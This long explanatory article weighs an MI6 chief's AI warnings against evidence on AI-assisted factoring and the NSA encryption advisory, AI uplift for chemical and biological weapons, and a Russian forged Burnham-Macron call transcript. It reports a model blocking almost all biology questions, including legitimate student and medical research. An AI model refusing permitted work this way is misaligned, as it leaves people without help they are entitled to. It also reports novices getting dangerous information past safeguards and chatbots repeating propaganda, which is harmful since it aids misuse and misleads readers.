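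Nobody has published a proof that factoring must be hard. Confidence in RSA comes from people's long failure to make it easy. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied the problem for about 350 years.

The bank can also use its private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real bank, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the maker. Someone who worked out a private key could therefore impersonate its owner as well as read messages.

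Many newer systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same jobs with shorter keys. The public key is a point on a curve, which the owner reaches by repeating a fixed step a secret number of times. An attacker has to work out that number. On a 256-bit curve, the best published general attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, making it roughly as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

### The factoring records of September 2026

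AI could weaken RSA by reducing the computing power that known factoring methods need, or by finding a better method. The records of September 2026 are an example of the first.

The record for the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one using Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that the agents had adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and run it on idle machines.

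The fastest published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. It looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For 55 the squares are 64 and 9, or 8² and 3². Their difference is (8 − 3) × (8 + 3), which is 5 × 11. For a large number, finding such a pair takes an enormous search, and the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln n)<sup>1/3</sup> (ln ln n)<sup>2/3</sup>),

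where n is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. The full formula has a correction term, so this version is good only for rough comparisons.

For an 896-bit number, ln n is about 621 and ln ln n is about 6.43. The cube root of 621 is 8.53, and 6.43 raised to the power two-thirds is 3.46. Multiplying these two results together and then by 1.923 gives an exponent of 56.7. The same steps for a 1,024-bit number give 60.1. The difference is 3.4, and exp(3.4) is about 30, so the longer key takes about 30 times as much work to break.

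| Key length in bits | Exponent | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 54.8 | About one-seventh |
| 896 | 56.7 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 60.1 | About 30 times |
| 2,048 | 81.0 | About 35 billion times |
| 3,072 | 96.2 | About 130 million billion times |

A 1,024-bit key is no longer safe against a wealthy attacker. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips could now break one. American standards ruled out keys of that length more than a decade ago, but some old equipment still uses them. Most websites that use RSA have 2,048-bit keys. Even if AI agents reduced the sieve's computation a thousandfold, breaking a 2,048-bit key would still take 35 million times the work of the September record.

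That margin applies only to the number field sieve, and a new method would have its own formula. The sieve's predecessor, the quadratic sieve, needs work of roughly exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)), which gives an exponent of 101.5 for a 2,048-bit key. The number field sieve lowered the exponent to 81.0. By these formulas, one mathematical idea alone cut the work by a factor of about 800 million. After a second advance of that size, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 44 times the work of the September record.

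### The warning of 2 December

The NSA and eight technology companies issued separate statements on the same day. In the most detailed advisory, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of National Security Systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand a future quantum computer. These systems are the American networks that hold classified information or support military and intelligence work. In a statement for the general public, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the civilian cyber agency CISA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

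The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. According to Tangermann (2026), they backed the government's guidance and urged organisations to speed up the move "as soon as possible". The article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstated the NSA's statement, since the agency had not said that anyone had broken any encryption.

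In a joint statement on 5 December, the day Metreweli spoke, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

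Key-length calculations cannot rule out this threat, and it gives Metreweli's warning about cryptography firmer support than her position alone could. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and that his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). MI6 may have had the same briefing.

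### Which codes the discovery may affect

The most detailed public guess concerns elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Filippo Valsorda maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, and he had three main reasons:

- The NSA told operators to look for systems that use any elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA among the methods to look for.
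- It accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary measures where post-quantum codes are not yet practical.
- It allowed a widely available "hybrid" that combines a post-quantum code with a 256-bit curve, although it had previously opposed hybrids. He took this as a sign of haste.

He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new method for quantum computers would not be a significant threat without a machine that could run it, and the NSA had mentioned no progress on building one.

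The list of curves is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that none of the listed methods is approved for national security systems, so the NSA might have told operators to remove them anyway. The change of policy on hybrids is harder to explain without some new worry. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the most common 256-bit curves, was broken.

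Schneier added that cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it needs clearly less work than its designers promised. In a hypothetical example, a new method might cut the work of finding a key on a 256-bit curve from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup>. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key.

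Bellovin also reads the advice as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, because the NSA still accepts RSA. But after a briefing on the discovery, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, posted that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then softened his tone and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Unlike Bellovin, Prince had been briefed, but he may have been giving customers cautious advice rather than describing what he knew.

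### Post-quantum codes, and whether AI threatens them too

Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and solve the elliptic-curve problem. Nobody has publicly shown a machine of that size.

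Post-quantum codes run on ordinary computers but use different mathematics. The US standards agency NIST published its first finished standards for them in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a grid in a confusing way, and an attacker has to find a grid point very close to a given position. Anyone could do this by eye in two dimensions, but there is no known fast method for hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer.

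But AI can search for attacks on lattices too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short but gives an attacker something extra to exploit. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Bellovin said the attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The NCSC also said the work did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

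Valsorda finds the episode reassuring because the AI laboratories have evidently been attacking the new codes and this was the best result they had found. His argument assumes that they had disclosed their best result, but they were withholding others at the time. Three days after he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their withheld findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards are still much younger than RSA, and AI models are improving, so withstanding AI attacks in 2026 does not guarantee that the standards will still do so in 2030.

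Hybrids offer some protection, because an attacker must break both codes to read the message. Another precaution is cryptographic agility, building a system so that its owner can replace one code with another without rebuilding the rest. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it as part of the move, on the grounds that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. An organisation that swaps RSA for ML-KEM but again builds its choice into the hardware may have to pay for the whole job twice.

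### How far Britain and the United States have got

Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Much of the public gets it without doing anything, through large online services and devices that update automatically. But the figure measures traffic, so a few very popular services can raise it substantially while thousands of old systems in hospitals, factories and government departments remain unchanged. Valsorda says ML-DSA, which is used for post-quantum signatures, is also far less widely available than the hybrid key exchange.

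American officials have published deadlines for the change. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June 2026, and the NSA already had a separate timetable for the systems it oversees. These are the main dates in both countries:

| Who | What they must or plan to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US National Security Systems | Choose new equipment that supports the NSA's approved post-quantum codes | 1 January 2027 |
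| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Agree on keys with post-quantum codes | 2030 |
| British organisations | Move their highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Use post-quantum signatures | 2031 |
| US government agencies | Finish the move | 2035 |

The two AI companies had expected their own move to take several more years. They know what the discovery is, so their haste suggests they expect someone to improve the attack or find it independently. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". The NCSC has kept its timetable, but Whitehouse said the dates "aren't optional". NIST announced on 3 December that it would soon bring forward the dates for retiring the old codes.

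Large organisations find even the later dates hard to meet. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Before replacing a code, an organisation has to find every place that uses it, including equipment whose maker may have gone out of business.

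Hostile states are already storing encrypted messages that they hope to read later, according to the NSA, so some information is at risk before any attack works. If an embassy sends a report in 2027 that must stay secret for 25 years, its encryption has to hold until 2052. Changing the encryption in 2035 does not protect a copy that an enemy has already stored. MI6 has particular reason to worry, because exposing an agent's name can endanger that person decades later. Signatures are less exposed to this danger, since an attacker cannot use a forged one to break into a system that has since closed. Valsorda therefore advises owners to protect the secrecy of messages first.

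### The case against alarm

Whitehouse said that the public "should not worry about their bank account security" and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He described it as a matter for national security, which fits an attack that only a government with a great deal of money and computing power could carry out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings, and he saw the problem as a long-term priority rather than an emergency.

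Bellovin argues for calm on the grounds that most people don't face the same enemies as the NSA. The agency protects some secrets for 75 years or more, but he isn't worried about someone reading his Amazon purchases that far in the future. His argument works for old shopping records, but it covers only secrecy. If attacks on digital signatures became easy, criminals could impersonate both banks and software makers, and ordinary people would have as much to lose as governments.

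Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries about the harm a panicked change of encryption could do. He compares it to doing the Y2K computer repairs without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes to a network can take important systems down. An organisation with limited staff also has to choose between replacing its encryption and installing ordinary patches, and attackers in Britain mostly get in through old weaknesses that they can exploit without new mathematics. A small firm therefore needs to install the patches first, while a government department with information that must stay secret for many years has to do both.

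Secrecy makes these choices harder because owners don't know which codes are weak and should be replaced first, and independent cryptographers can't check how practical the attack is. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the method because publishing it would also help attackers. They say that they test their models for such abilities so that defenders have time to act. Soghoian accepts that the facts are still emerging but objects that the experts who know them have had to promise silence. He also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for its own spying. If it had, an earlier warning would have given everyone more time to change codes. There is no public evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified files could confirm or rule this out.

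## AI and access to chemical and biological weapons

Metreweli warned that AI "might accelerate access" to chemical and biological weapons, The Straits Times reported. Researchers have tested this by giving some people AI models and others only the internet. The models helped novices a great deal with questions and computer work but much less with laboratory work. However, the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic now treats its newest models as able to give meaningful help with known weapons.

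### What access means

Someone who wants a chemical or biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, hands-on skill and a way to stay hidden. A language model has the most direct effect on knowledge, because it can find, explain and combine published research far faster than a beginner can. It cannot supply materials, and some sellers check who is ordering. It can describe a laboratory technique or comment on a photograph of a result, but the user still has to practise. A model might also offer advice on concealment, but using a commercial model leaves a record with its developer, unlike running a downloaded model on one's own machine.

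Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference between what people achieve with AI and without it. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners complete a task using the internet alone, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and AI. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The comparison group is essential because a model's answers can look alarming but provide no uplift if a search engine would have found the same information.

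### Questions and computer tasks

AI models do best on written tests. A leading 2025 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a set of hard virology questions, even in the experts' own specialities. AISI reported the same year that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting experiments.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this ability. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it. About 90% of participants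 said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the multiplier compares two low scores. Novices got about 5% of answers right without AI and 17% with it, so they were still poor at biology. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so better users could have got more out of the same models.

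Written tests are also becoming less useful as a warning. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Models' recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that specialists think matter more for real risks.

### Plans that nobody carried out

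A planning trial comes closer to what an attacker would do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which tested an unreleased model for Amazon. The 527 participants had little scientific training, mostly a college course or two in a relevant subject. Each wrote a plan for an imaginary attack. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and others used it on a second day to improve a plan they had written without it. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

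The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved the same measure of quality in both new and revised plans. The improvement also had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale. The table gives the experts' ratings of the plans that people made with AI. For the chance of delivery, it gives the lower of two average estimates, one from scientific experts and one from security experts.

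| Type of weapon | AI instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

In the chemical trial, the model often taught as well as an expert, but its users' plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. An alarming transcript alone is therefore poor evidence of uplift. The test was strict and could miss a real but smaller effect. For example, AI improved the security side of revised chemical plans, but not enough to count as uplift. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological uplift before release, and the uplift did not appear in a repeat test.

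Trained scientists seem to gain more from AI. In trials of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write laboratory protocols. Those who had the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, but graders considered none of the protocols fully workable.

Some developers compare a new model with a rival instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either Beam or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. Such a comparison can show whether releasing another model adds to the danger, but not how much danger existing models have created.

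### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

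Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

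The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025 but provides little evidence about a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Active Site, which ran the trial, adds in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

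Repeating the trial with more people or newer models would take time. According to the AI evaluation group METR (2026), a team of four worked on this one for more than a year. The leading developers release several generations of models in that time.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Written tests usually ask a model an expert's questions and grade its answers. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and still has to carry out the advice by hand. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

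The usual explanation for the trial's result was therefore "tacit knowledge", know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Working for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they and a colleague examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing pieces of DNA, which people could do entirely on a computer.

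The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41%. This is an upper estimate of how the others would have done, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

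The models in the earlier trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but users still need practice to improve their manual skills. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a new trial would probably find more uplift than the earlier one.

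### How developers rate their models

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking weapons. AISI publishes test results but gives models no overall risk rating, so the most explicit ratings come from the companies.

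Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, puts them above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June the company had called the same judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

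The next model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's tests, in which teams used the model to work on substitute research problems. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no team's proposal scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

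Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with the rating but asked what score would have changed it. The question is fair because the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It also revised its threshold for new weapons in August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September decision, noted that the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour.

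### What the safeguards block

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a question to Fable 5 touched on a risky subject, an older and less capable model answered it instead.

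At its launch in June, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions because, Anthropic said, skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This also blocked legitimate questions from students and medical researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in virology and toxicology. Much vaccine research falls within virology, so the remaining rule still blocks useful work unless the researcher has been vetted.

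In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped scientists from using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily, as no law required it to. The cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Most trials have studied novices, however, and the cases suggest that this is the wrong group to study if the main danger comes from trained scientists. No large public trial has measured how much AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work.

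### Doubts about the danger

*AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that many scientists think existing precautions are enough. It also describes an experiment in which drug-design software listed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To turn one of those molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being killed by it.

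History partly supports sceptics. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attacks with biological agents killed nobody. Few groups have had both its resources and its wish to kill at random. The record supports sceptics less on chemical weapons, because the cult's nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that sceptics treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they believe the simplest route to causing harm does not require that skill. The laboratory trial supports them on basic skills, since more than half of the internet group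 learned to grow cells, but counts against them on the whole sequence, which about 94% of participants failed to complete in eight weeks.

People who worry about rare disasters also argue that a small increase in attackers' abilities can matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack that could kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That averages 100 deaths a year, and doubling the chance would add another 100. Nobody knows the real probability, so the argument supports cheap precautions, such as checking who orders risky materials, better than it supports blocking most biology questions.

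### How much of her sentence the evidence supports

The warning's "might" is well supported for biological weapons. The evidence for "accelerate" is strongest for trained people, whom AI already helps plan and analyse research faster. In trials, novices with AI got through some steps faster, but there was no clear increase in the number who finished. The warning is less well supported for chemical weapons, since the Amazon study found no material uplift and most other trials covered only biology.

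Her sentence also covers state weapons programmes. American intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active chemical or biological programmes, which already employ scientists and can obtain materials. AI would speed up these states' development of weapons more than it would give them access to weapons.

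## A faked phone call, autonomous weapons and the claim that AI accelerates conflict

Metreweli told the forum that people use AI "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust". AI can drive mistrust by making deception easier and more personal, and it can accelerate conflict by giving people less time to judge what an opponent is doing. Her example of deception was an invented phone call between the British and French leaders, but nobody has shown that AI produced it. There is better evidence that AI helps Russian campaigns publish more and armies choose targets faster.

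### The invented call

On the blogging site Medium, an anonymous user named Well-wisher81 posted a supposed transcript of a call between Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It was in Japanese with an English translation, and the user did not say where it came from or why it was in Japanese. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) dates the post to 30 November, while Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, dates it to 1 December.

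The forged text dates the call to 16 October. In it, Macron wants to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029, and Burnham wants Russia to lose Crimea and Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic that NATO countries separate from the rest of Russia. Burnham also offers MI6's help against "troublemakers" in Europe and says the service's experts are sure Russia would not use nuclear weapons to keep Kaliningrad. So when Metreweli called the story "completely fake", as The Straits Times reported, she was defending her own service as well as the prime minister.

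The account had no followers when the story took off. *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript* (Lisova, 2026) describes how the story spread, drawing on work by the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo. CAJ News Africa, a South African outlet, ran it before it became popular in Russia, and two other South African outlets copied it. In 2019 CAJ had republished material from a news agency linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Pro-war Telegram channels began posting the transcript at 9:14 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December, and within 13 minutes both main state news agencies had reported it. More than 1,900 Telegram posts followed in just over three hours.

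That timing suggests coordination, because a state news agency that found such a document by chance would normally take longer to check it. According to Cole (2026), in *Fake Russia call between leaders of UK and France could fuel escalation*, one Telegram channel said that national media had been ordered to report the transcript and were unhappy about it. Meduza, citing unnamed people with links to the Kremlin, traced the idea to the Social Design Agency, a political consulting firm that works for Russia's presidential administration. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous claims, but the agency has done similar work before. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes leaked files that link the agency to a 2025 video, passed off as a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya, about the Ukrainian president's supposed luxury property.

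Downing Street told Lead Stories that the two leaders did not speak on 16 October and that it publishes a summary of every call the prime minister has with another leader. A government could leave a secret call off its list, so the document itself is stronger evidence that the call was faked. Its Japanese version gets Burnham's name wrong, and its English version contains the phrase "we must make ensure". Nobody has produced a recording or explained where the text came from. Medium suspended the account for breaking its rules.

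The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said there was "no doubt" that the call was real. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds" to believe in it but offered no evidence, according to The New Indian Express's *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, admitted that it might be fake but still used it to raise the possibility of a nuclear strike. Moscow summoned the British and French ambassadors. Britain and France replied in a joint statement, calling the transcript a "crude attempt at disinformation", as quoted in Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call* (2026).

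Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said people could see through the story "a mile off", according to Al-Monitor's *UK top diplomat slams 'desperate' Russia tactics over Burnham-Macron call 'nonsense'* (2026). Some Russian Telegram channels mocked it too. But a forgery can be useful even if few people believe it. Lavrov cited this one when he ruled out negotiating with Macron or Burnham, and a source told Meduza that it was meant to push Europe out of the Ukraine peace talks. On 4 December two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, raised it in a meeting with European and Ukrainian officials, according to Meduza's *The Kyiv Independent* (2026). One person familiar with the meeting thought the envoys did not believe the transcript but "played along".

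### Whether AI made it

Metreweli mentioned the call while predicting that Russia would spend much more on misinformation and that AI would expand personalised manipulation. In the sentence Reuters quoted, she did not say that AI had produced the transcript. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) relays a Guardian report that her words "the peril is real" referred both to AI-enabled cyberattacks and to that week's Russian fakes.

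The available evidence suggests a careless human translator. Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist who lives in Ukraine, found mixed styles of numerals within one line, a missing character, which is a typical learner's mistake, and a common word spelled in a way he thinks translation software would not choose. The forger's spelling of "Andy" also makes sense if the name was first written in Cyrillic, so Hirano suspects a Russian original. InternetUA's *Очевидний фейк": японець знайшов грубі помилки у злитій "стенограмі* (2026) reports his analysis. Hirano has worked for Ukraine's state news agency and is not neutral, but anyone who reads Japanese can check the errors. The errors do not rule out the use of AI to draft the original.

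The transcript was not personalised either, since everyone saw the same text. Soviet intelligence used a similar route in 1983, when it planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that the United States had created AIDS. That story took years to spread around the world, while the fake call reached the Kremlin's spokesman in about two days. Telegram and obedient state media are enough to explain the difference, even without AI.

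### What AI adds to Russian campaigns

Other Russian operations have certainly used AI. During France's snap election in 2024, a site called Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth") published a deepfake (a video generated or altered by AI) in which a car dealer's employee appeared to say that the Ukrainian president's wife had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) linked the site to a Kremlin-connected operation that also filled the site with AI-generated articles.

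The best measurement of AI's effect on the volume of propaganda comes from DCWeekly, a fake Washington news site with ties to Russia. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories. Daily output more than doubled, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. Both the quantity and the quality of the articles were modest.

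The volume of disinformation has continued to grow. Euronews (2025) reported that researchers at the security company Recorded Future found at least 200 new fake media websites between January and September 2025, 141 of which posed as French. The researchers attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a Russian network accused of interfering in elections in the United States, Germany and Hungary. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) says the network is believed to include former employees of Prigozhin's "troll factory".

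AI saves propagandists money mainly because checking a post takes less time than writing one. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated that a propagandist would save money even if only about a quarter of a model's posts were usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. But cheaper text does little to help the propagandist find an audience.

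Reach depends much more on who repeats a story. In May 2025 pro-Russian accounts claimed that a tissue on Macron's table was a bag of cocaine, and one post drew more than 20 million views, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Foreign Ministry accuses Macron and Merz of drug use* (2025). The footage was genuine. In UNITED24 Media's *How Russia Got Everyone in France Talking About Macron’s Tissue*, David Colon, a French expert on disinformation, says the share of people who believe such stories is fairly stable while the number who see them varies. He therefore regards journalists as a target too, because even critical coverage brings a story to more people.

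Most influence campaigns do not get that far. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert operations that had used its models, two of them Russian, and found that none had meaningfully increased its audience by using them. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications* examined Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. It found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, though they studied only one platform and could not rule out small effects.

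Russian contractors also have a reason to exaggerate their impact. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), the historian Thomas Rid read leaked files from the Social Design Agency and found that it showed its funders Western alarm about its work as proof of success. A contractor could present a week of headlines and a mention by the head of MI6 as proof that the fake call succeeded, whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

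Cheaply produced articles may also reach readers by a newer route, chatbots that search the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* used different questions and found a rate of 5%. Its researchers suggested that chatbots mostly repeated the network's claims on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. A search about a famous fake such as the Burnham call would also turn up the denials.

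### Whether AI messages persuade people

AI can write propaganda about as persuasive as a person's. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this on 8,221 Americans in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using real articles from covert campaigns, mostly from Russia or Iran. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the originals and 43.5% of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020. When a person improved the instructions or discarded weak articles, the AI versions were as persuasive as the originals.

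The evidence is mixed on whether personalised messages, which Metreweli stressed, are more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people and tailored some of them to the reader's age, politics and other traits. The tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the general ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 live. Where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 won 64% of the time if it had its opponent's personal details. Without them, it did about as well as a human.

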